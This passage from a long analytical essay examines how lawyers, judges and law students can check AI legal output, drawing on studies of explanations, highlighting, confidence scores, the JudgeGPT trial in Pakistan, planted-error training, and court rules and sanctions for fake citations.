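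A more accurate tool would make this problem harder to see. Suppose only 5 in 100 answers were wrong and people behaved the same way. The explanation group would miss three of the five errors and reject two right answers, for an accuracy of 95%. The full-article group would miss one error but reject about nine right answers, for an accuracy of 90%. A firm that looked only at accuracy would choose the explanations. But the full article would be better if missing an error were more than about four times as harmful as rejecting a right answer, as it usually would be in a court filing.

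The experiment provides limited evidence about explanations in general, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. They had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes objected anyway. Participants therefore had reason to think they were getting an independent check. Their situation was more like that of a lawyer who runs a brief through a second chatbot than that of one who reads a tool's own reasoning.

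The explanation group also could not open the article. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, where the evidence was always available, explanations did not significantly increase the use of wrong predictions (32% and 39% with the two kinds of explanation, 36% without). With about 70 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference of several percentage points. However, just over half of the people who got explanations opened every document, compared with 83% of those who got none. Explanations may be fairly safe when they point to a source on the same screen, but riskier when they replace it.

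*VArify* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases that link facts to one another) could put too much trust in wrong AI answers that came with helpful-looking visualisations.

People who saw passages accepted fewer right answers, perhaps because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm an answer. Irons and colleagues chose the paragraphs whose wording most closely matched the AI's answer. In a court opinion, the closest match could be an argument the court went on to reject or a line from a dissent. Showing two or three sentences on either side would often reveal this.

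### Highlighting in the original document

Highlighting keeps a passage in its context. The best evidence on it from people with legal training is an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues. In early 2022, 206 students from nine US law schools read three complaints and answered questions about the allegations and the strength of each case. Blue shading marked the words that had most influenced an AI model's one-sentence summary of the complaint. This highlighting cut the time students took by about 30%, while one-sentence summaries made no difference.

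Students with highlighting took just under 16 minutes on average, and those without AI took just over 22. Students with both highlighting and a summary took longer than those with highlighting alone, although the evidence for this difference is weaker. All four groups averaged between 85% and 88% on the factual questions. The test for equal quality could rule out only differences of more than half a standard deviation, or about seven percentage points, so highlighting may have caused a small loss of accuracy that the experiment could not detect.

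This test measured efficiency, not whether students could detect planted errors. The researchers used only complaints for which two attorneys had judged the AI's summary good enough to publish, and 58 of the 100 they considered met that standard. The students also knew what they were looking for and could tell when they had found it, whereas a lawyer looking for errors does not know how many there are or when to stop.

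The experiment grew out of the study by Norkute and colleagues in which two reviewers checked AI summaries faster with this kind of shading. Norkute and colleagues also tried highlighting the words shared by the summary and the complaint, but this saved no time. Drawing attention to relevant words is therefore not enough to make highlighting useful.

Highlighting the text that influenced the AI could also steer readers away from whatever the AI overlooked. In a parallel study with the same students, Nielsen and colleagues found that highlighting did not change the share of time readers spent on each part of a complaint. That is reassuring, but the researchers had not planted anything important in the unhighlighted text. They could test this risk by putting the decisive fact in a paragraph the AI had ignored and seeing whether highlighting makes readers more likely to miss it.

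### Stated confidence

A confidence figure is quick to read, but it helps only if it is well calibrated, meaning that answers marked 80% are right about 80% of the time. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, the AI was wrong equally often whether its stated certainty was high or low. Participants had no way of knowing this, and they used its prediction 63% of the time when certainty was high and 47% when it was low. Their response would have been sensible with a well-calibrated tool.

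Doubt expressed in words may also help. Warren and colleagues cite another experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance. In Warren and colleagues' own experiment, longer explanations of the AI's uncertainty did no better than a percentage alone, and some participants found the explanations contradictory.

A lawyer who sees a single confidence figure, such as "75%", for a whole legal answer cannot tell which part to check. The tool might be right about *Taylor* and wrong about the deadline. A separate figure for each claim would be more useful, but it would not verify the claim, because it comes from the same system as the answer. AI tools have, for example, given confident but wrong answers about Indian contract law.

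### Automatic citation checks

An automatic database lookup can catch *Vellacourt*. Citators, such as Shepard's on Lexis and KeyCite on Westlaw, go further by listing later decisions that cite a case and warning when a court has overruled it. The list may also lead the lawyer to a case the AI left out.

Checking whether a real case supports a particular sentence is much harder to automate. Irons and colleagues mention research tools, including FactScore and AlignScore, that assess whether generated text is accurate, with "varying levels of success". A lawyer could use such a tool to decide which citations to read first, but skipping the ones it marks as accurate would bring back the problem of using one AI to check another.

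A green tick next to *Taylor* may only mean that the software found the case, but a hurried lawyer could think it means the case supports the conclusion. "Case found" is a more accurate label than "verified", and the software could add "support not checked" until somebody has read the passage.

### What a legal interface has to show

Nine of the 17 public defence professionals interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* described current AI output as unhelpful or unreliable for their work. One defender, whose example was about temporary insanity in Missouri, complained about answers that cite real cases for rules those cases do not contain. Another asked about the standard for ordering a mistrial because of conduct after the trial. The tool returned a case in which the first trial had ended in a mistrial, but the decision was about a later trial and the mistrial was not at issue.

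That case would pass an automatic citation check, and its link would work. Highlighting the word "mistrial" might make it look more relevant. To expose the mismatch, the software would have to show the question the court decided next to the claim the case was cited to support. The lawyer could then see within seconds that the case was about something else. Quoting the court's own statement of the question would be safer than asking a language model to summarise it, since the summary could repeat the mistake.

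For the Missouri example, the software would have to show the sentence in which the court states the rule. If it cannot find such a sentence, it should report that instead of showing the nearest match. It should also show whether the sentence comes from the majority, a dissent or a party's argument, and whether the court was deciding the point or only mentioning it.

Video evidence is easier to design for. Nearly all the interviewees wanted AI to help with material such as body-camera footage, which can run to many hours per case. One wanted a tool to give the time at which an officer reads a suspect the Miranda warning about the right to remain silent. The defender could jump to that moment and listen in seconds, while finding it unaided could take hours. As with the large mazes, checking takes far less effort than doing the task alone. But if the transcript garbles the warning, a search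 will miss it, and the defender could wrongly conclude that the officer never gave it. Playing the minutes around the arrest would be a sensible check before making that argument in court.

How hard it is to check AI output also depends on where the lawyer uses it. One defender pointed out that an AI tool used during oral argument would have to be almost perfectly reliable, because a lawyer cannot stop mid-sentence to verify its output.

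Omissions remain the hardest errors to expose. One untested idea is for research tools to list the cases they retrieved but did not cite, with a sentence from each. If the bankruptcy tool had found *Kontrick* but left it out of its answer, the lawyer might notice it in the list. If the tool never found *Kontrick*, the list would look complete without it, and she would still need to run her own search.

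## Training lawyers and judges to check

Software can open a cited opinion at the right page, but the lawyer still has to read it and know what would make the citation wrong. Training is supposed to build the habit of checking and teach lawyers what to look for. In the largest trial of AI training in a court system, a course greatly increased judges' use of AI, but the trial did not test whether they became better at catching the AI's mistakes.

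### The JudgeGPT experiment

*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes a field experiment with 1,559 trial judges in 118 Pakistani district courts. The researchers worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes by keyword, passes the ten best-matching passages to the model, and cites them in footnotes that the judge can open.

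All the judges were offered six 90-minute evening lectures with home assignments and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT. They also learned that it can invent citations and that they should check its answers against the sources. The generic course covered legal research tools, machine learning and AI bias, but not how to use JudgeGPT.

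| | JudgeGPT and targeted course | JudgeGPT and generic course | Generic course only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges assigned | 1,197 | 180 | 182 |
| Logins per judge after 40 weeks | nearly 60 | about 20 | no access |
| Prompts per judge after 40 weeks | over 200 | under 50 | no access |
| Use some AI tool at least weekly (estimated) | 68% | 61% | 55% |

The targeted course clearly increased use of JudgeGPT, but its effect on AI use in general is less certain. The academy trained the targeted group in three waves, and only the first, in spring 2024, showed a clear rise in weekly AI use. In the third wave, which took the course at the same time as the two comparison groups, weekly use rose by about eight percentage points. That rise was within the margin of error and close to the seven points for judges who had JudgeGPT and the generic course.

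Use of JudgeGPT also fell. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in at least once, but in May 2026 only 234 of 1,531 did. Some judges may have switched to newer chatbots, whose use JudgeGPT's logs would not record.

### More use and better-judged use

More use creates more opportunities for error. If JudgeGPT is wrong 5% of the time and a judge catches half of its errors, she will miss about one error over 50 prompts and five over 200. To miss no more over 200 prompts than over 50, she would have to catch almost 90% of the errors. The 5% error rate and the 50% catch rate are assumptions, because Mehmood and colleagues report neither.

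The trial's best evidence of better judgement is a difference in what judges used JudgeGPT for. On average, open legal questions made up 40% of a judge's conversations, improving existing text 17%, writing new text 15% and finding authorities 12%. Judges who took the targeted course used JudgeGPT for a larger share of improving and summarising text, and a smaller share of open legal questions, than judges who had JudgeGPT and the generic course. The targeted course had warned that the model is especially likely to hallucinate when answering open questions.

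Choosing a safer task for AI is part of critical thinking, but it is different from checking an answer. Users can also think a task is safer or riskier than it is. In the Minnesota trial, strong memos got worse when students revised them with AI, so using it to improve text is not always safe. And if JudgeGPT answered most open questions correctly, judges who stopped asking them may have relied on it too little.

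In about 18% of an average judge's conversations, the judge handed over a substantial part of the work, such as deciding whether to grant bail or writing the reasons for a ruling. The prompts cannot show whether judges then examined the AI's answers carefully.

Judges' support for using AI in judicial work rose by about 0.23 points on a four-point scale with either course. Warnings about hallucination therefore did not make them noticeably less supportive. Judges may still use AI carefully, but we would also expect this result if the warnings had little effect.

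A direct test would have taken little extra work. More than 95% of the enrolled judges submitted at least one assignment, so the researchers could have given all three groups an AI memo with planted errors as one assignment. They could then have compared how many errors each group caught and how many sound authorities it rejected.

### Speed and quality

Mehmood and colleagues used court statistics to estimate the effect on speed, comparing districts by the share of their judges who took the targeted course in spring 2024. They estimate that a district where 20% of judges took it resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024, or 6.3% of the average district's yearly total.

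This effect seems too large for the amount of use. The same estimate implies that if every judge in an average district took the course, the district would decide 32% more cases. Judges reported deciding about 115 cases a month, so each would have to decide roughly 36 more. From March to August 2024, when almost all registered users came from the first wave, they averaged about ten conversations a month, so each conversation would have had to produce three or four extra decisions. One good template could save time in many cases, but an effect this large needs stronger evidence.

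Several features of the comparison could have inflated the estimate. Judges volunteered for the programme, so the share of trained judges in a district depended partly on who signed up. The number of cases resolved in Pakistan also rose by half between 2023 and 2024, and districts may have contributed to that rise for reasons unrelated to AI. The paper's summary table lists the share of trained judges as averaging 1.68 and reaching 48, although a share cannot exceed 1. If this is more than a labelling mistake, the estimate is unreliable. Even if the effect is real, it combines the effects of access to JudgeGPT and of training, because the comparison groups started only in 2025.

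Appeals did not increase. In a district with 20% of its judges trained, appeals per resolved case are estimated to fall by less than 1%. This is mildly reassuring, but losing parties may not appeal a bad decision because they lack money or do not notice the error. It will take years to see how often higher courts reverse the decisions.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the course. It preferred the later opinion about 59% of the time for judges who took the targeted course and 42% for those without JudgeGPT. Two Pakistani lawyers who graded 90 pairs agreed with the model in 71% of comparisons that were not ties, and with each other in 73%.

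That makes the model a reasonable substitute for a lawyer, but the improvement is only marginally significant and is based on 259 judges. Opinions by judges with JudgeGPT also contained more AI-generated text, and a GPT grader may give higher scores to prose that resembles its own. There is also no evidence that the targeted course improved quality more than JudgeGPT access with the generic course, for which the estimate was even higher, though very imprecise.

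### Students who have met fake citations

Many law students discover AI errors themselves, whereas the judges in the targeted course heard about them from a lecturer. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026), a study from India, suggests that discovering errors firsthand may make students more careful. The study combined a test of three AI systems with a survey of 380 law students.

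In early 2026, researchers gave each AI system 60 scenarios, most of them on Indian contract law, and asked for a verdict, a supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10. They defined the high-confidence error rate as the share of all answers that were wrong and had a confidence score of at least 9.

| | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Perplexity | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 53 | 46 | 41 |
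| Wrong answers | 7 | 14 | 19 |
| Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
| High-confidence error rate | 6.7% | 15.0% | 31.7% |

Every wrong answer from Meta AI came with a confidence of 9 or 10, so users could not rely on its score to spot errors. ChatGPT had the highest average confidence but the fewest confident errors, because it made fewer errors overall. John and colleagues acknowledge that they may have encouraged overconfidence by prompting the systems to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict.

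They also argue that the systems struggled with a 2018 reform because older judgments outnumber newer ones in the training data. In one scenario, Perplexity invented a seven-day period for a seller to remedy a breach, when the statute requires at least 30 days' written notice. But each system got only one fewer question right on the reform than on the ten questions about damages and contract terms, which is too small a difference to support the theory.

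The survey asked students how often they check AI answers against a textbook or law report, on a scale from 1 to 5. The 160 students who had come across fake citations several times averaged 4.2, while the 80 who had never come across one averaged 2.8. John and colleagues report no significance test, but chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a gap this large between groups of this size.

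The gap is harder to explain. Being misled may teach students to check, but students also discover fake citations by checking. If every student received ten fake citations in a year, a student who looked up 80% of her citations would find about eight fakes. One who looked up 10% would have a 35% chance of finding none, and would then truthfully answer that she had never met one. Students who reported meeting a fake would therefore check more, on average, than those who didn't, even if finding one changed nobody's behaviour.

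Other differences between students could also produce the gap. Final-year students may use AI more, and so encounter more fakes, and may have had more research training. The scores are self-reported, and a student who remembers an embarrassing fake may rate herself as more careful than she is. John and colleagues concede that the survey cannot establish which came first, since it recorded both answers at the same time.

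A teacher could run an experiment to test whether finding a fake citation makes students check more citations later. A randomly chosen half of the class would find a fake citation in an exercise, while the other half would do the same exercise with sound citations. If the first half checks more citations in a different assignment a month later, finding the fake probably caused the difference.

### Practice with planted errors

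A course could give every student that experience deliberately. The teacher starts with legal questions that have settled answers, and has two lawyers independently confirm that the model memo is correct. She then inserts errors, including both false statements and omissions, and preferably ones that AI tools have made, such as Perplexity's seven-day period. Some memos should contain no errors, and some of the sound authorities should be unfamiliar, so that students cannot do well by rejecting everything.

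Feedback should come soon after each memo, while students remember what they did. It should identify the errors they missed, the search that would have revealed each one, and the sound authorities they wrongly rejected.

The final test should come weeks later and use a different area of law, some new types of error and fewer errors per memo. Otherwise it may only show that students remember the exercise. A comparison group should spend the same amount of time on ordinary AI training.

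Airports already use a version of this called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real bags and immediately tells the screener whether she caught the fake threat. Planting errors in a law firm's live work would be riskier, because a fake citation could end up in court if somebody forgot to remove it. Practice memos avoid that risk, but lawyers reviewing them know they are being tested.

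Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested this kind of practice in the laboratory in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). Volunteers searching for rare targets missed fewer when they had short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback. The practice helped them keep a better criterion for deciding whether a target was present. A shift towards suspicion would help lawyers if it led them to look up more citations, but it would do harm if they just deleted whatever looked odd.

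*Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), by Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey, reports an experiment closer to AI advice. Twenty-four people ran a simulated control system with software that diagnosed faults. Some experienced wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that these could happen. Those who had experienced them checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. This supports letting trainees experience errors rather than only warning them, but the study was small and did not involve legal reasoning.

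Evidence from medicine suggests that general AI training is not enough to prevent mistakes when AI advice is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Doctors who received wrong advice in three of six cases scored about 73%, while those who received only correct advice scored 85%. Because every doctor had taken the training, the trial cannot show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

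No published trial appears to have tested practice at finding planted errors on lawyers, judges or law students. John and colleagues propose, but have not tested, "hallucination detection labs" in which students at Indian law schools would look for faults in AI answers.

### Failures, routines or legal skill

Most courses on AI start with how models fail, which takes little time to teach and corrects some dangerous misunderstandings, such as the belief that a detailed citation must be real. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that provide or use AI systems to ensure that their staff have enough "AI literacy". *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (Gültekin-Várkonyi, 2025) applies this requirement to courts and law firms and offers a questionnaire to help them assess risks and benefits, but does not test whether the questionnaire changes anyone's behaviour.

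Knowing about a risk is often not enough to make people act on it. In the Indian survey, 82% of students knew that submitting fake cases could put them in contempt of court, yet more than half said they checked AI answers only "sometimes". Lessons about AI errors also go out of date. A lawyer who learned in 2023 to look for invented cases may miss a false quotation attributed to a real case.

A checking routine gives lawyers steps to follow whether or not they feel suspicious. For each important claim, a lawyer could read the relevant passage in the authority itself, look for later decisions and run one independent search for contrary authority. The last two steps are the most useful for catching omissions. A supervisor can also see more easily whether a lawyer followed these steps than whether they obeyed an instruction to "be critical".

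But routines can become box-ticking, as happened with the spreadsheet of citations that Feldman kept in *Flycatcher*. Alex Haynes and colleagues (2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of surgical patients after eight hospitals introduced a safety checklist, but David Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall when hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists. Differences in how seriously staff used the checklists may explain the different results, although the first study had no randomised comparison group and may have overstated the benefit.

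A lawyer can follow every step, read *Taylor* in full and still miss that its rule does not answer her client's question. Noticing this requires legal skill, which takes years to build, so a firm cannot rely on it to protect next month's filings.

In a sensible course, practising lawyers would therefore spend a few minutes learning how models fail and most of their time applying a checking routine to memos with planted errors. The JudgeGPT course combined warnings, checking and practice, so we cannot tell from its results which part mattered. A trial could give one group of lawyers only a lecture, a second group a lecture and a routine, and a third group both plus practice with feedback. If the third group caught no more errors than the second, firms could skip writing the practice memos.

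### Should first-year students wait?

Law schools have time to build legal skill before introducing AI, as Schwarcz tries to do by banning it in his first-year classes. The main argument for waiting is that students need their own standard for judging AI answers. A student who has never worked out a rule from conflicting cases may not notice when a chatbot has left out a case. Students who struggle without AI also learn what they find difficult, which a polished AI answer can hide from them and their teachers. A year without AI gives the school a baseline for students' unaided skill too, if it uses supervised exams.

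The arguments against a ban are partly practical. Students can use a chatbot at home, so a ban on coursework use may mainly disadvantage those who obey it. Nearly four in five of the Indian students had already come across a fake citation, and 71% had no formal training in the ethical use of AI. In the United States, many students take legal jobs in the summer after their first year, and an employer may hand them an AI tool on their first day. If their school has taught them nothing about checking AI output, they will have to learn on real clients' cases.

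A ban may also prevent some learning, since an early start with AI seems to have helped the Minnesota students. But they were in their second and third years, so they already had some of the skills a first-year ban is meant to protect. A beginner might benefit more from a clear explanation, or might be less able to tell when it is wrong.

Law schools can teach students to check AI output without having them use AI. First-year students could write their own memos without AI, then look for planted errors in a printed AI memo on the same question. They would practise checking but still have to read the cases themselves first. John and colleagues would go further and let students use AI, grading them on how well they find its faults, which seems better suited to later years.

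American law schools could test these options fairly easily, because they usually divide first-year students into sections that take the same courses together. A school could randomly assign some sections to a ban, others to a ban with printed AI memos, and the rest to supervised AI use. At the end of the second year, all students would write one memo without AI and check another that contains planted errors. One school would have too few sections for a precise answer, so several would need to run the same trial.

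## Review duties, certification and sanctions

Rules of conduct apply to every lawyer who signs a filing, including those who never attend a course. The rules on legal AI require lawyers to understand the tool and verify its output. Under many of these rules, a lawyer's signature certifies that she has done so, and courts can sanction her if the filing turns out to be false. Only the lawyer sees whether she verified anything, so the rules depend heavily on what happens after a failure.

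### How much checking the ABA expects

The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, published its first ethics guidance on generative AI, Formal Opinion 512, in July 2024. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which bind lawyers only in states that have adopted some version of them. Under the opinion, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of a tool's "capabilities and limitations", and may rely on others' expertise to get it. As Williams explains, the amount of verification required depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer may check less if her experience with the tool gives her a "reasonable basis for relying on its results".

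The opinion gives the example of a lawyer who wants to use AI to summarise a large number of long contracts. If she first checks the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and finds them accurate, she does not necessarily have to read all the rest. The opinion does not specify how large the smaller set should be. If she checks 20 summaries and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, because a tool with that error rate would produce 20 accurate summaries in a row about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, 70 of 500 summaries would be faulty. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, she would need to check about 300 summaries and find no errors, so she would save reading on only 200 of the 500 contracts.

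Lawyers have less freedom with court filings. Under the opinion, they should review AI output before submitting it and correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and failures to include controlling authority. This covers omissions as well as false citations, but the opinion does not explain how to find them.

### New York's optional rule

The New York Unified Court System adopted its own rule, Part 161, effective 1 June 2026. Its *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026) says that courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers, or require them to disclose that use, because their existing duties apply to every paper however they drafted it.

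The duty to review AI-assisted papers is in a model rule that courts may adopt or ignore, but a June 2026 notice to lawyers from the New York Unified Court System described the duty as if it applied everywhere. Where a court has adopted the rule, anyone who uses AI, including people without a lawyer, must "carefully review the paper" and check for themselves that no case, statute or other material in it is invented. By signing, they certify that they did this review and that the paper contains no invented material.

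A judge can check the second claim by looking up the citations, but usually has to take the first on trust. The certificate is also narrower than the ABA's guidance. In the fictional bankruptcy answer, it would cover *Vellacourt*, which is invented, but not *Taylor*, a real case that does not support the conclusion, or *Kontrick*, which the answer omits. New York lawyers already certify that their papers contain no frivolous legal arguments. That certification would cover some misused cases, but a plausible argument that overlooks a contrary decision is not always frivolous.

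The New York State Bar Association's *Is This AI Rule Necessary?* describes a New York bill that would require any court paper drafted with generative AI to come with an affidavit disclosing that use. Disclosure could help judges decide which papers to examine closely, but it wouldn't show whether the lawyer had checked the AI's output.

Certification requirements also vary in which uses of AI they cover. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that Judge Broderick's standing order requires no certification when lawyers use generative AI for research. This exception seems strange because research is where a tool is most likely to supply a case that does not exist.

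### Awareness under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the companies that supply high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under Article 14(4)(b), those people must be able to remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", which the Act calls automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias.

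Annex III of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to help judicial authorities, or others acting for them, research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to particular facts. Similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk. The category excludes purely administrative tools, such as software that removes names from judgments. It also excludes research tools intended only for law firms, even if they make the same mistakes as tools sold to courts.

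Suppliers can also avoid the high-risk duties by concluding that their system poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work. Laux and Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews this assessment before the system goes on sale, and that people may over-rely on a system that is only meant to support them. Summarizing the parties' arguments could count as preparatory work, yet a judge who reads only the summary will miss any argument it leaves out.

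The AI Act explicitly requires the supplier to make awareness of automation bias possible. The court or ministry that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this should include making them aware of automation bias, but the Act does not expressly say so. None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

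Even then, the awareness duty will be hard to enforce because awareness is a state of mind. A single bad decision does not prove automation bias, since the judge may have considered the output carefully and agreed with it. Researchers normally detect the bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, but repeating a court's decisions as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the instructions judges received or the time they spent on each decision. An expert would also need to know the right decision, and often the only way to check the result of one legal procedure is to use another.

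Making people aware of the bias may not change what they do either. Laux and Ruschemeier fear that suppliers will treat the duty as a requirement to display a warning. Tiredness, workload and screen layout affect how readily people over-rely on AI, and a warning changes none of them. A court could reduce over-reliance by giving judges fewer cases a day, even if the judges became no more aware of the bias.

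Suppliers might also overcorrect and design systems that encourage judges to reject sound output. The Act mentions over-reliance but not algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that this may have been a choice to tolerate human error in order to keep human control. But ignoring a correct authority may harm a defendant as much as accepting an invented one.

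They suggest that the technical standards now being written for the Act should refer to current research, and mention testing each oversight arrangement as a possible but costly "gold standard". The tests with planted errors described earlier would suit this. A supplier could be required to show that a sample of judges caught most of the errors and still accepted most of the sound output, which is easier to verify than whether the judges felt aware of a bias.

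### Six cases that did not exist

American courts can punish a lawyer for citing a fake case without proof of automation bias. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* began as a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer, Tom Withers, and a city in Mississippi. In late 2025, Judge Sharion Aycock of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi could not find six of the cases cited in the parties' briefs, four cited by the city and two by Withers. Her *Sanctions Order* of 8 June 2026 mentions no complaint from either side about the other's citations.

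Each side had an out-of-state lawyer who wrote the briefs and a local lawyer who also signed them.

| Lawyer | What she or he did | AI policy at the firm | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kathleen Wilson, for Withers | Drafted with AI and did not verify the authorities | None | $2,500 |
| Shauncey Ridgeway, local lawyer for Withers | Discussed drafts but did not check the citations | Yes | $1,000 |
| Kathryn Williams, for the city | Researched with AI and did not verify the results | Yes, requiring verification | $3,500 |
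| Mark McClinton, local lawyer for the city | Let his colleague add his signature to papers he had not read | None | $1,000 |

The largest fine went to the lawyer with the clearest instructions, a partner at a Texas firm whose policy required lawyers to verify the output of its new research software independently. Most of the professional courses she took in 2025 had covered AI. She first told the court that the designer had built the software for the states where her firm usually practised, which did not include Mississippi. When Aycock questioned this, she said it was supposed to cover the region. Aycock found that she had known the tool was not designed to produce Mississippi cases and had used it in bad faith.

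She also argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were fake. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted an earlier Alabama decision, *Johnson v. Dunn*, which called such a result "a stroke of pure luck". In that case too, a lawyer had filed invented citations, despite his firm's internal controls. The *Sanctions Order* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama records that three lawyers confirmed an AI application had produced them. Punishing lawyers who happen to be right makes sense if the aim is to make lawyers check their citations, because a lawyer who already felt sure of the law would otherwise have little reason to open the cases.

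Aycock barred the two out-of-state lawyers from appearing in her district for two years, removed all four lawyers from the case and referred them to disciplinary bodies. The trial planned for March 2026 did not take place, and both clients had to find new lawyers.

*Withers* and *Johnson* show that a policy does not guarantee checking, but not that policies are useless. If half of all lawyers worked at firms with a policy, and having one halved the risk of citing a fake case in a filing, a third of the lawyers caught would still come from firms with policies. Sanctions orders also leave out any fake cases that policies kept out of filings.

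### Procedure in place of evidence

James Bryan Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, thinks legal institutions are asking lawyers to check AI output in proportion to the risk without evidence of how often the tools fail and how easily reviewers catch the failures. He analysed the AI rules and guidance that apply in New York and concludes that institutions ask for this evidence and, when they cannot find it, rely instead on procedures such as policies, training, pilot projects and human review.

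The state bar association, for example, acknowledged that no independent benchmarks were available but still told lawyers to vet tools for reliability. New York's courts approve AI products for staff use on the basis that the products are technologically safe, which does not mean they suit a particular legal task. Guidance for legal aid organisations tells them to track error rates themselves. But as with the 20 contracts, a small office's own test may not distinguish a good tool from a dangerous one, and nobody collects the results.

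He contrasts this with electronic discovery, in which software sorts large collections of documents to find those relevant to a lawsuit. Lawyers can review a sample by hand and estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found, and courts have accepted such evidence for over a decade. An AI-written brief is harder to evaluate because it has no fixed set of right answers.

Williams describes a test in which Liu and colleagues put errors into legal briefs and had AI systems look for them. The system that found the most errors caught 83% of them, but more than half of its warnings were about correct citations. The systems found invented cases reliably but had trouble finding misrepresented ones. These results can help a firm choose checking software, but the test did not measure how many errors a tired lawyer would notice.

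*Withers* is a poor example of his argument. He writes that the Texas firm's policy told lawyers to verify but not how much verification the tool and the task required. But the lawyer verified nothing, and no one needed an error rate to know that looking up four case names would have exposed the problem.

### Reading every cited case

This suggests a simple reply to Williams. A lawyer who reads every case she cites will discover which ones are invented and, if she reads carefully, most of those that are misquoted or misused. This check works whether the tool is wrong 1% or 30% of the time, so she can do her duty without knowing its error rate. US federal courts already expect anyone who signs a brief to do this reading.

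The reply fails for omissions. A lawyer can read every case in the bankruptcy answer and never meet *Kontrick*, so she has to search for missing authorities and decide when to stop. Suppose there is a chance *m* that the tool has left out a controlling case, and each independent search has a chance *s* of finding it. After *k* searches that find nothing, the chance that a case is still missing is

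*m*(1 − *s*)ᵏ / [*m*(1 − *s*)ᵏ + 1 − *m*].

If *m* is 20% and *s* is 70%, the risk falls to 7% after one search and to about 2% after two. With a better tool, for which *m* is 2%, the risk is already that low before any search. These numbers are invented, and two similar searches may miss the same case, but the calculation shows that a lawyer needs to know the error rates to judge whether a second search is worth the time.

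Still, lawyers had to decide when to stop searching long before AI, and they relied on junior colleagues without knowing their error rates. A lawyer can do the same research she would have done without the tool and stop when new searches keep returning the same cases. This satisfies her duty without evidence about the tool, but it uses up much of the time the tool saved. Williams is therefore right that lawyers need better evidence before they can safely check less, but wrong if he means that they cannot check properly without it.

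Professional rules also give lawyers a weaker incentive to look for omissions than for fake cases. The ABA's model rules require a lawyer to tell the court about a directly adverse decision from the controlling jurisdiction if her opponent has not, but only if she knows about it. She would have to disclose *Kontrick* if she found it, but not if she never searched. Not searching may still be a failure to represent her client competently, but a court is less likely to notice that than a citation to a case that does not exist.

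### Whether punishment changes behaviour

For a lawyer who weighs only her own costs, a sanction encourages checking if

chance of a false citation × chance of being caught × cost of being caught > cost of checking.

Suppose checking a brief takes three hours at $300 an hour, an unchecked brief has a 10% chance of containing a fake case, and the court catches half of the briefs with fake cases. The expected cost of a $3,500 fine is $175, compared with $900 for the check. Checking would save money only if being caught cost more than $18,000. Losing a client and facing a two-year ban could easily cost more than that, so the fine may be the least important part of the punishment in *Withers*.

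If the court discovered every fake case, the threshold would fall to $9,000. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review of research on crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that people respond more to the certainty of being caught than to the severity of the punishment. Lawyers may differ from other offenders, but courts could make detection much more certain by automatically looking up every citation when a brief arrives. These lookups would do little to catch omissions or misused cases.

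Deterrence also requires lawyers to know about the risk and think about it at the right moment. Wilson, who represented Withers, claimed not to have known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. Wilson apologised at a hearing on 20 January 2026. On 16 and 18 March, she filed two documents containing nonexistent cases and statutes in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, having again relied on AI output without verifying it.

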